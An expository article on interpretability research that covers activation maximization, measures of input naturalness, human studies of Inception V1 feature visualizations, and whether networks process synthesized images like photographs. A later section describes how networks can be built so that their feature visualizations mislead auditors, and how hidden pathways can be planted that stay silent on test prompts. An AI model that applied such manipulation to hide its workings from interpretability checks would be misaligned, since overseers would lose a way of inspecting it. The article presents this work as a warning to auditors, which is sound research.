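# Natural and off-distribution inputs in the study of neural network features

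## Why inputs are synthesized, and what it means for them to be natural

Interpretability researchers study how a neural network turns an input into an output. The network passes the input, such as an image, a sentence or a computer program, through many layers of arithmetic, each of which produces a list of numbers. Researchers often study one of these numbers by finding inputs that make it large. They can search existing data for such inputs or build new ones. Built inputs often make the number larger than anything in the data does, and they often look strange, like images full of noise or strings of word fragments from several languages. Researchers disagree about how much such inputs reveal about the way a network ordinarily works, partly because the word "natural" is used loosely.

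### Features, activations and the search for a maximum

A *feature* here means a neuron, channel or direction inside a network whose activation someone is studying. A neuron is one entry in the list of numbers that a component of the network outputs. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) count 768 neurons in the output of one layer of BERT, an early language model. A channel is the same neuron repeated at every position of an image, and a direction is a weighted combination of neurons. A feature's *activation* on an input x, written f(x), is its value on that input. In a language model, a feature has a separate activation at every token (a word or piece of a word), so summarizing a whole text with one number requires choosing the last token's activation, the largest activation or the average.

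Single neurons are often awkward things to study. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that one neuron can represent several concepts, and that networks also spread one concept over many neurons. The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a partial remedy. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active directions out of a large dictionary. If h is the list of activations at some point in the model, the autoencoder computes

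z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The W's and b's are learned weights, σ sets low values to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training pushes ĥ towards h and penalizes active entries in z, so that only a few are active. Each entry of z corresponds to one direction in the dictionary, called a *latent*, and the entry's value is that latent's activation. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses dictionaries of about 16,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

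*Activation maximization* is the search for an input that makes a feature's activation as high as possible:

x* = arg max f(x)

The idea goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which added the condition that x must have a fixed length as a vector. Without such a limit, a search on a first-layer neuron would never end, because the neuron takes a weighted sum of pixels, and doubling every pixel value doubles the sum. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to the average length of images in the dataset. They did not hold individual pixels to their legal range, because doing so gave worse results on handwritten digits. Anything added to a search that pulls its results towards natural inputs is called a *prior*, and the fixed length was a very weak one. When researchers show the result to people as an explanation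 of the feature, the procedure is called *feature visualization*.

Three kinds of search are common in the literature, and they differ in where new candidates come from. Gradient search computes how f changes with each part of the input, then changes the input to increase f. For images, this means making small changes to pixels. Text tokens are discrete, so the search uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and then tests them. Grammar-constrained search builds candidate programs from the rules of a formal language, so every candidate parses. Researchers can also have a language model write the candidates, often after showing it texts that already activate the feature, and keep the ones that score well.

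### What a corpus search cannot do

A simpler method than synthesizing inputs is to run the network over a large collection of real inputs and list those on which the feature is most active, called its *top corpus examples*. This is the standard approach for the latents of sparse autoencoders.

The most obvious limit of a corpus search is that it returns only text the corpus contains. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, studied a network they had trained on 566,435 image captions. One neuron feeds into the prediction of the word "race". The five-word sequence from the corpus that activated it most was about a finish line and a horse, with an activation of 9.45. Gradient search returned an ungrammatical jumble of horse and motorcycle words that reached 13.32, and Poerner and colleagues concluded that the neuron responds to both kinds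 of racing. Because the jumble contains both, it doesn't show how much each contributes. Testing the motorcycle words alone would help show this. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, describe a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and also to the misspelling "exmaple". The misspelling is rare, so a corpus search would find it only after going through a great deal of text.

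A subtler difficulty is that properties of real inputs are correlated, so a list of top examples does not show which property the feature depends on. Cardoso and colleagues point out that if every text about some subject in the corpus is in French, the examples cannot show whether a latent tracks the subject or the language. Poerner and colleagues add that if a corpus has no ungrammatical sentences, a neuron may appear to have learned syntax even though this was never tested. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued for synthesis mainly because optimization separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause.

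Synthesizing inputs takes less compute than a pass over a corpus when a study covers a handful of features, or a combination of features that nobody has indexed, but more when it surveys thousands. A pass over a corpus takes the same compute for one feature as for thousands, whereas every synthesized input needs its own search. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per run on one GPU, so a single run for each of 16,000 latents would take about 15 days.

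Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, also value synthesis because it gives the experimenter control over what the input contains. Cardoso and colleagues go further and speak of causal grounding, since a synthesized input demonstrably causes the activation. This slightly overstates the advantage of synthesis, because a real sentence also causes its activation, and an experimenter can swap one word of it and observe the effect. The methods differ in how far from the data they let the experimenter go.

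Synthesizing inputs far from natural data has drawbacks. Sajjad and colleagues note that generated text is often nonsensical and hard to analyse by itself. Image searches without regularizers tend to produce high-frequency noise. Olah and colleagues also concede that a corpus shows a feature at every level of activation, while a search usually produces only one extreme. A strong prior has its own drawback, because the more of the picture it supplies, the harder it is to tell what came from the network.

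### Valid, natural, readable, faithful

The *natural distribution* is the distribution of inputs that the network was trained on or receives in use. These two can differ, since users type things that no training set contains. An *off-distribution input* is one that is very improbable under the natural distribution. People often say that an input is "realistic" or "makes sense", which conflates four separate matters.

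A *valid input* follows the formal rules of its domain. For example, a valid program parses, and a valid image has pixel values within range. Ordinary text meets this requirement almost automatically, because a language model can process any sequence of tokens. But a search can produce inputs that don't correspond to any tokens. When Poerner and colleagues ran gradient ascent directly on the lists of numbers that represent words, the results had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 would mean the same direction. An input can also be valid but unnatural, such as a program of forty nested empty loops, which parses but isn't something a person would write.

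A *natural input* is one with reasonable probability under the natural distribution. A *human-readable input* is one in which a person can see a pattern. Machine-compressed web code is natural, since it is common in training data, but it is nearly unreadable. Conversely, Cardoso and colleagues' raters could often recognize the intended pattern in prompts that were gibberish as sentences, though they were also shown the latent's explanation and its top corpus examples.

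A *faithful conclusion* is instead a statement about the feature that is true of how the network behaves on natural inputs. "This neuron responds only to horse racing" is based on a natural caption but is probably unfaithful, since people also write captions about motorcycle races. The better description of the neuron came from a string of words that no one would write.

### How researchers measure naturalness

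For text the usual measure is *cross-entropy*, the average surprise of a language model at each token. For a text of n tokens t₁, …, tₙ it is

H(t) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower means more predictable. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token slices of the Pile, a large public text collection, and found a mean of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. A value of 3.7 corresponds to an even choice among about 40 tokens at each step (e^3.7 ≈ 40). They treat anything below 6, roughly two standard deviations above the mean, as within the distribution. A *fluency penalty* puts the same quantity into the search, which then maximizes f(t) − λ·H(t) for some chosen weight λ.

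Because cross-entropy is an average, it can hide a single very unlikely token. If eleven tokens each have a surprise of 3 and a twelfth has a surprise of 14, which means a probability below one in a million, the mean is (33 + 14)/12 ≈ 3.9. That is almost exactly typical, yet the unlikely token may be the one that drives the feature. Low values can also mislead. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) observe in *ContextBench* that very low cross-entropy often signals the same word repeated over and over, so they accept only texts between 3 and 9. They chose that range to match human writing, using other models and texts of 10 to 100 tokens. Its upper limit is far above Thompson and colleagues' limit of 6, and the field has no agreed threshold.

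The formula can be checked against human ratings of fluency. Graham and colleagues did this on a subset of examples and found a correlation of 0.94 between rated fluency and low cross-entropy. But raters judge whether a text reads well, and they don't know how often boilerplate, log files or broken markup occurs in training data. They will mark such text as unnatural even when it appeared there millions of times.

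A third approach is to check whether a synthesized input activates roughly the same neurons as natural inputs do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compare the rank order of activations in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity of two photographs of different classes. They call the test necessary but not sufficient, so failing it is evidence against a visualization, but passing it proves little.

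The same caution applies to the many experiments that overwrite a network's activations midway and observe the output, because the overwritten state may be unlike anything a natural input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call this divergence harmless if the later computation ignores it. In the simplest case, the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, and adding a vector v with Wv = 0 changes nothing because W(h + v) = Wh. They call the divergence pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs never use. Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim being tested, since one that leaves the final output unchanged can still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer.

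Distance from natural activations cannot tell these cases apart. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, silent on every test prompt, so that they knew which interventions reached the expected answer by the wrong route. They then measured how well distance to the nearest natural activation identified those interventions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", the scores ran from 0.21 to 0.46, below chance, so the wrong-route cases tended to lie closer to natural activations than the right-route ones. A better test forced later neurons back into their natural range and measured how much of the answer disappeared. It scored 0.82 or more when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but on the three larger models it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when only the combination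 of neurons was unusual. These are edited activations, and perhaps no input could produce some of them, so the result applies to synthesized inputs only by analogy, but it is still a reason not to treat closeness to natural activations as proof that an answer came by the right route.

### Two questions about a feature

Researchers can study what usually makes a feature's activation rise and fall on natural inputs. They can also study what function the feature computes on all possible inputs, including those that never occur. An off-distribution input is good evidence about that function, but may not show how the feature usually behaves.

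A closely related question arises in research on crediting a prediction to its input variables. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of assigning credit. One breaks the correlations between variables, and so evaluates the model on combinations that may be impossible in reality, while the other keeps the correlations. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index got no credit when the correlations were broken, but got some when they were kept, because it is correlated with variables the model does use. They argue that the choice of method depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model computes, while a biologist looking for genes behind a drug response cares about the process that produced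 the data. The comparison with neural network features is imperfect because the biologist is interested in the world rather than a network, but for features too, neither approach is wrong in general.

### A worked example

Let a feature compute

f = x₁ + 3·x₂

where both variables can take any value from 0 to 1. In natural data x₁ is uniform on [0, 1], while x₂ is independent of it and uniform on [0, 0.1].

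Because f always rises with both variables, activation maximization over the whole unit square returns x* = (1, 1), where f = 1 + 3 = 4. Resetting x₂ to zero leaves an activation of 1, so x₂ supplies three quarters of the total. A researcher would reasonably report that the feature mainly detects x₂.

On natural data x₂ never exceeds 0.1. The highest possible activation is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, and x₂ supplies 0.3 of it, or 23 per cent. To see what usually moves the feature, compare variances. A uniform variable on an interval of width w has variance w²/12, which gives

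Var(x₁) = 1/12 ≈ 0.0833

Var(3·x₂) = 9 × 0.1²/12 = 0.0075

The variables are independent, so the variances add up to 0.0908, of which x₁ accounts for 0.0833, or about 92 per cent. "Mainly a detector of x₂" is therefore a badly wrong description of ordinary behaviour, though it describes the function correctly, since a unit of x₂ counts three times as much as a unit of x₁. Anyone who expects to see inputs with x₂ = 0.5 eventually needs to know this.

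A prior that keeps x₂ below 0.1 would move the answer to (1, 0.1). That input is natural, but it still doesn't show the 92 per cent, because a maximum is a single point. Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Every function a·x₁ + b·x₂ with a and b positive and a + b = 4 has its maximum of 4 at (1, 1) and its minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so a perfect search returns the same result for all of them. At (1, 0), however, the activation equals a, which can be anything between 0 and 4. No rule for guessing it from the search result can guarantee an error bound below 2, half the full range, and always guessing 2 achieves that bound. The theorems cover neural networks in general. Among linear functions like this one (plus a constant), the result fails to hold only for those with a single input variable.

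Natural data can also fail to identify a function when the variables are not independent. Suppose x₂ is always exactly a tenth of x₁. Then f and the function 13·x₂, which ignores x₁, both equal 1.3·x₁ on every natural input, so no amount of natural data can distinguish them. Two off-distribution inputs are enough to distinguish them and find f's coefficients, since f(1, 0) = 1 and f(0, 1) = 3.

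## Synthetic images against photographs as explanations of Inception features

Much of the evidence on whether synthesized images help people understand a feature concerns one network, Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet). It is a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. It is a convolutional neural network (CNN), so it applies the same small filters at every position of an image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert visualized all its channels for *Feature Visualization*. According to Google's announcement of the paper, the pictures seemed to show edges in the early layers, then textures, patterns and parts of objects. Researchers in Tübingen later tested what people could do with such pictures, and found that ordinary photographs often helped them more.

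### From noise to a picture

The search starts from an image x of random noise. A pass through the network gives the feature's activation f(x), and a pass backwards gives the gradient ∇f(x), which states for every pixel and colour how fast f rises as that value rises. The search adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η · ∇f(xₜ)

Here η sets the size of the step. For a channel, f is the average activation over all positions in the image.

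Optimizing an image with nothing else added raises the activation but fills the image with fine, high-contrast patterns in which a person recognizes nothing. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why, but they trace part of the problem to layers that skip positions as they scan the image. In one dimension, a window three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every other pixel twice and the pixels in between once. The doubly covered pixels tend to get larger gradients, so each step adds a faint checkerboard to the image, and these accumulate. The number of input values also matters. An input to Inception has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and tiny changes to all of them, each in the direction that raises f, can produce a huge activation without forming any visible shape. The same sensitivity allows *adversarial examples*, which are images altered slightly to make a network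 misclassify them.

One remedy is to shift, scale and rotate the image by small random amounts before every step. If T is this random transformation, the search follows the gradient of f(T(x)), which in effect maximizes the average activation over many slightly different views. Shifting one-pixel-wide stripes by one pixel swaps light for dark, so their effects on the activation tend to cancel across views. A curve fifty pixels wide hardly changes under such a shift, so its contribution remains after averaging.

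Olah and colleagues also treat the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the search adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels. In photographs, low-frequency waves are much stronger than high-frequency ones, so the strengths are scaled to give every frequency equal energy. The strength of wave k is xₖ = sₖ · uₖ, where sₖ is its typical size in photographs and uₖ is the number that the search adjusts. A plain gradient step then changes xₖ by η · sₖ² · ∂f/∂xₖ, so for equal gradients a frequency that is ten times weaker in photographs grows a hundred times more slowly. With Adam, the optimizer they used, the slowdown is closer to tenfold, because Adam rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. They treat colours similarly, using the correlations between colours in the training set.

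The full procedure runs for 2,560 steps. At each step, it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

These methods all depend on assumptions about which inputs count as natural. The frequency scaling copies a statistic of photographs. It doesn't move the maxima of f, but it changes which ones the search reaches, and Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. Using random shifts is based on the assumption that exact pixel alignment doesn't matter to the feature. Limiting rotation to 5 degrees allows for features that detect vertical or horizontal lines, which full turns would mix together. An older method, blurring the image at each step, removes real edges along with the noise. Olah and colleagues place these methods on a scale from no regularization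 to picking photographs from the dataset, with stronger priors, such as a generator trained on photographs, near the photograph end. They say that weak regularization gives images with little connection to real use, while strong regularization brings back misleading correlations.

An essay by the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers kept changes to the method when they made the pictures easier for people to read, which is a test of readability only. The essay adds that nobody has shown that networks make no use of high-frequency patterns in real photographs, so a regularizer that removes these patterns may remove part of what a feature detects. A clear picture is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned clear concepts, since researchers adjusted the method until the pictures were clear, though this doesn't make the pictures wrong.

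### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether the pictures help people predict what a feature does. On each trial, a participant saw two photographs in the middle of the screen, one that activated the feature strongly and one from the 20, out of 50,000, that activated it least. Reference images at the sides showed what raises and what lowers the feature's activation, with nine of each in the standard layout. Participants clicked on the photograph they expected to activate the feature strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer. The references were either synthetic images from Olah and colleagues' code or photographs with extreme activations, which are top corpus examples on the strong side. A control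 condition had no reference images.

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with CNNs, and covered 45 channels in nine layers, from mixed3a near the input to mixed5b near the output. Borowski and colleagues drew 36 channels at random and picked the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4 per cent of trials with synthetic references and 92 ± 2 per cent with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors. Without references, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On correctly answered trials, participants were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and reported the highest confidence much more often.

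A second experiment tested 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, on 80 channels from five of the layers. Experts and lay people did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs. The experiment also varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 65 ± 5 per cent for synthetic images and 73 ± 4 per cent for photographs. With the standard nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 72 ± 4 per cent for synthetic images and 91 ± 3 per cent for photographs. The additional images raised accuracy by about 18 points for photographs but only about 7 for synthetic images. This may be because nine photographs differ in most respects other than what the feature detects, so a viewer can look for what they share.

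In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison online with 130 participants per reference type. Accuracy was 65 ± 3 per cent with synthetic images and 84 ± 3 per cent with photographs. This gap of 19 points matches the second laboratory experiment, whereas the gap in the first was ten points, so the widely quoted figures from the first experiment, 82 and 92 per cent, may well understate the difference.

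Some channels reversed the average result. On the channel hardest with synthetic references, four of ten participants chose correctly, against nine of ten with photographs. On the channel hardest with photographs, these results were reversed. Ten answers per channel are few, and extreme cases out of 45 will look more extreme than they are, but it would be rash to assume that photographs explain every feature better.

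Synthetic images almost always activated the channel about ten times as strongly as the chosen photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search once the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any meaningful content. The recognizable parts of a visualization seem to emerge only at activations far above those of real images. Determining whether the network processes such images in the usual way requires examining its other activations.

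### Covering part of a photograph

The main argument for synthesis is that it can separate what causes an activation from what usually accompanies it, but a participant could do well in this first task without knowing the cause. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore designed a task about interventions. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who has learned that a channel responds to a dog's eyes rather than to dogs in general should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

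The main analysis covers 250 crowd workers, each of whom judged 18 pairs, one for each of 18 channels. As references, each worker saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, or nothing. Workers without references were right 60 ± 3 per cent of the time, and those with synthetic images 67 ± 4 per cent. Workers with the other three kinds of reference were right 66 or 67 per cent of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no significant advantage for synthetic images over any of them. The two lead authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object, without any information about the channel, gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time.

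*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's utility as how much more accurately people predict a model's behaviour with it than without it. By that measure, synthetic images had a utility of roughly 30 points in the first laboratory experiment and 7 points here.

This is evidence against a large causal advantage for synthetic images, but the test was coarse. The square covered 40 per cent of the image's width and height, or 16 per cent of its area, so it can easily hide a dog's eyes together with the rest of its face. The test also used only eighteen channels, and with margins of 3 to 5 points it could have missed a modest advantage. The photographs lost the lead of 10 to 19 points they had when people chose between whole photographs, and were level with synthetic images when people had to say which part mattered.

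The covered photographs are themselves slightly off-distribution. Zimmermann and colleagues checked how much this affected the network and found that its top five predictions for the covered and original images overlapped in 97.8 per cent of cases. Overlap is a lenient criterion, but the squares don't seem to have completely disrupted its predictions.

### Larger and newer networks

Inception V1 was already old when these experiments took place, and later networks might have features that are easier to explain. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave crowd workers Borowski and colleagues' task for nine networks with 6.8 to 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. About 30 people judged each of 767 features. The experiment collected over 130,000 responses, of which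 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network Zimmermann and colleagues tested, and none of the newer networks did better than Inception V1. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for all seven networks on which they were tested. The researchers left the two vision transformers, a newer type of network, out of this comparison because the usual method doesn't produce coherent images for them. Synthetic images helped considerably more on a network trained to resist adversarial changes than on the ordinary version of the same network. This fits the idea that sensitivity to tiny patterns is part of what spoils visualizations, though photographs were still far more helpful for the specially trained network.

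For two of the networks, the experiment also used less extreme query photographs. When these came from around the 99th percentile of a feature's activations instead of the very top, accuracy with synthetic references fell close to chance. Accuracy with photographic references also dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Even a photograph at the 99th percentile activates the feature more strongly than 99 out of 100 photographs do. People had learned to recognize the extremes but learned little about the ordinary range from either kind of reference. This weakens both the case for synthetic images and, equally, the idea that a handful of top photographs explains how a feature normally behaves.

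### What the task rewards

In the photograph condition of the first task, the strong references and the correct answer come from the same dataset and have similar activations, so a participant can succeed by matching appearances. Borowski and colleagues similarly write on their project page (2020) that the question comes down to which central image is more similar to the strongly activating ones.

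A computer program that only compares images can reproduce most of the human results. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), let s(q, E) be the average visual similarity between a query photograph q and a set of references E. With E⁺ for the strong references and E⁻ for the weak ones, the program computes

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

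for the strong query q⁺ and the weak query q⁻, and turns the difference into a probability of answering correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))))

The constant α is the only number fitted to human answers. The similarity measure comes from other vision models, so the program's only information about the network under study comes from the choice of images. With photographs as references, its scores correlate with people's at 0.98 across networks and at 0.80 across single features, where noise in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. Differences in how alike the photographs look account for most of the differences in people's scores, though people may do more than match appearances.

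Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel give the example of a feature that detects feathers. Photographs that strongly activate it will mostly show birds. A participant who concludes that the feature detects birds will still choose correctly nearly every time, because the strongly activating query image probably shows a bird too. But the conclusion is not faithful to the feature, because it fails on a natural photograph of a feathered hat.

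Borowski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that photographs have an unfair advantage. They reply that explanations are mainly meant to cover behaviour on natural inputs. They add that synthetic images were supposed to be more precise because they are free from the limits of real photographs, and that this precision should have helped with photographs too. The first reply is good if the goal is to know what usually activates a feature. The second works only if the trials require precision, and telling apart the two ends of a feature's range seldom does. The experiment with covered squares required more precision, and synthetic images at least matched photographs there.

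*Mechanistic Interpretability*, a summary of this work by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states that feature visualization conveys no more information to people than simple baselines do. This claim is broader than the experiments support, because they measured only predictions about photographs, and a visualization could convey information that those predictions don't use.

### What the images are for

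Olah and colleagues describe a use that differs from both tasks, in which researchers form a hypothesis from synthetic images and test it against photographs. A simple visualization of one feature looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then added a term to the search that pushes several images to differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they revised their guess to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the feature most strongly were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat. The added term can also make unrelated objects appear, commonly eyes.

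The experiments barely test this use, in which an investigator works back and forth between synthetic images and photographs. Participants saw a fixed set of images and could not form a guess and ask for new images to test it. The closest condition, in the 2021 experiment, mixed five photographs with four synthetic images and did no better than either kind alone. This suggests that showing both kinds side by side adds little, at least for judging covered squares.

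The experiments also don't address questions that are hard to answer from a set of top photographs. With synthesis, a researcher can ask how an image would have to change to activate a second neuron as well, or follow how a feature develops during training. Olah and colleagues valued synthesis partly for this flexibility, and did not think the pictures would ever be enough by themselves. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a Google Research sequel that they and others published the next year, acknowledged that the earlier work had not connected neurons to what the network does in practice, and proposed combining visualization with other methods.

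The claim that synthetic images isolate causes could be tested more fairly than it has been. For the feather detector, the two query photographs could show a feathered hat and a bird whose feathers are out of sight. Both are natural inputs, but anyone who thought the feature detected birds would choose the wrong one. If the claim is true, synthetic images should work better than photographs as references for such pairs, but none of the experiments selected its pairs this way.

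## Whether a network processes synthesized images as it processes photographs

People who study a synthesized image usually predict a feature's response to photographs less well than people who study other photographs. One possible reason is that the network processes the two kinds of image differently. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) warned that a visualization encourages viewers to assume it represents the neuron's behaviour. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos et al., ICML 2024) examined that assumption by building networks whose visualizations mislead, measuring how an ordinary network processes visualizations, and proving limits on what anyone can infer from a maximum.

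### Networks with misleading visualizations

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training images, which for an ImageNet classifier are photographs. But the network also produces activations for any other arrangement of pixels, including noise and the intermediate images generated as a search turns noise into a visualization. Because training doesn't include these images, two networks that give the same outputs for every photograph can still give different outputs for all other images.

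Geirhos and colleagues turned this observation into an existence proof. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D a unit that responds to doughnuts. If the search never passes through an image that could be a photograph, some network contains a unit N with

N(x) = F(x) for photographs x

N(x) = D(x) for images x on the search's path

Activation maximization on N then follows D's gradient at every step and produces a picture of a doughnut, although N does not respond to doughnuts in photographs.

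They built such units into Inception V1 by adding a small classifier that distinguishes synthetic images from photographs and switches between the two behaviours. The classifier was right on 99.5 per cent of held-out images, which shows how easily a network can tell visualizations from photographs. With misleading visualizations throughout the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Another construction, in ResNet-50, relies on the fact that visualizations activate units far beyond their range on photographs. Added components stay at zero within that range and dominate the unit's output above it. All 512 units in one layer then had almost the same visualization, and accuracy did not change. The altered ResNet-50 also gave the same predictions as the original on all 5,878 photographs in NINCO, a collection of objects that belong to no ImageNet class.

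In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result without changing the network's architecture or reducing its performance much. They also proposed a defence.

These results matter most to an auditor who receives a network from someone with a reason to hide what it does. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a regulator cannot rely on feature visualizations of a network that somebody else trained. They also cite other work that changed a unit's top photographs without changing its visualization, so top corpus examples are not safe from manipulation either.

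The existence proof is little evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with. Visualizations of Inception's class units often show recognizable parts of the right object, which would be very unlikely if training on photographs had no influence on how the network processes synthetic images. The same filters process both, so some of what the network learns from photographs also applies to synthetic images, but how much has to be determined by experiment.

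### Comparing activations layer by layer

To compare how a network processes synthesized images and photographs, Geirhos and colleagues visualized units in the last layer of an unaltered Inception V1. Each of these units stands for one class, so it is clear what the unit should respond to. Photographs of cats activate intermediate features such as paw detectors. If a visualization of a cat class reaches the class unit in the same way, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as the photographs do.

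For two images, they took all the activations in a layer, replaced each by its rank, and computed the correlation between the two lists of ranks (Spearman's correlation). It is 1 when the order is identical and about 0 when the lists are unrelated. Three averages are needed for each layer: S_same for pairs of photographs from the same class, S_diff for pairs from different classes, and S_vis for a visualization paired with photographs of its own class. The normalized similarity is

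r = (S_vis − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff)

which puts photographs of the same class at 1 and photographs of different classes at 0.

Geirhos and colleagues compared only a sample of image pairs, because comparing all the photographs in the ImageNet validation set across 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. They drew ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

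Through about the first two thirds of the layers, r stayed close to 0, meaning that a visualization of a cat class was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes were. In the last third, r rose. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. But they argue that to explain how the network processes photographs, it should at least match them in the middle layers, where features respond to parts of objects.

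The normalization can magnify tiny differences. Suppose S_same is 0.22 and S_diff 0.20 in some layer. A visualization at 0.20 then gets r = 0 and one at 0.22 gets r = 1, though they hardly differ. Geirhos and colleagues dropped a layer only if the two baselines were less than 0.01 apart. The class of a photograph probably matters least in the earliest layers, so the low values there are weaker evidence than those in the middle layers.

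The comparison also depends on where features appear in the image, because the correlation treats each position separately. The largest layer has 802,816 activations (64 channels at 112 × 112 positions). Visualizations tend to repeat a pattern all over the image, while a photograph often has one object near the centre, so some of the dissimilarity may come from the same channels being active in different places. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing images would show how much of it does.

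A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail the test only because they are off-distribution. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two baselines with photographs from NINCO and from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes as ImageNet, on which networks lose 10 to 15 per cent in accuracy. Even in NINCO, photographs of the same class resembled each other much more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar subjects alone therefore do not explain the result. But NINCO still consists of photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that visualizations may lie much further from ImageNet than NINCO does. Drawings, or photographs with added noise, would have been a better control.

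### Why the late layers converge

Some agreement in the last layers is unavoidable, because the search makes the class unit as active as possible and photographs of the class activate it too. That unit alone would barely affect the correlation, since it is one of 1,000 in its layer. But an image that activates it strongly must also activate the features that feed into it, and those features also feed into related classes. A visualization of one dog breed will probably activate the units for other breeds, as a photograph of that breed does.

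Geirhos and colleagues stress that similar activations in late layers can result from different activations in earlier layers. For example, suppose a neuron computes h = a + b, where a measures fur and b measures eyes. A photograph with a = 5 and b = 0 and a visualization with a = 0 and b = 5 both give h = 5, and if everything later depends only on h, all later activations are the same for both images. A researcher who saw only the visualization would conclude that the neuron detects eyes and miss its response to fur.

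A classifier has to discard detail, so any two images of a class should differ early in the network and converge later, as photographs of a black cat and a white cat do. The normalization accounts for this by comparing visualizations with pairs of photographs, and the visualizations still begin to resemble their class unusually late.

### Different activations and different causes

The inference from dissimilar activations to a different cause has a gap, because many of a layer's activations may be irrelevant to the class unit. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, distinguish a neuron's activation from its contribution to the network's output. A simple measure of the contribution of a neuron with activation h to an output y is

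c = h · ∂y/∂h

which is small if the output hardly depends on the neuron, however active the neuron is. Melander and colleagues used a refinement that averages the gradient over several steps. For 50,000 photographs in ResNet-50, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, at every layer they examined. Highly active channels sometimes lowered the output. For the class "black widow", removing 2 per cent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on other classes mostly intact.

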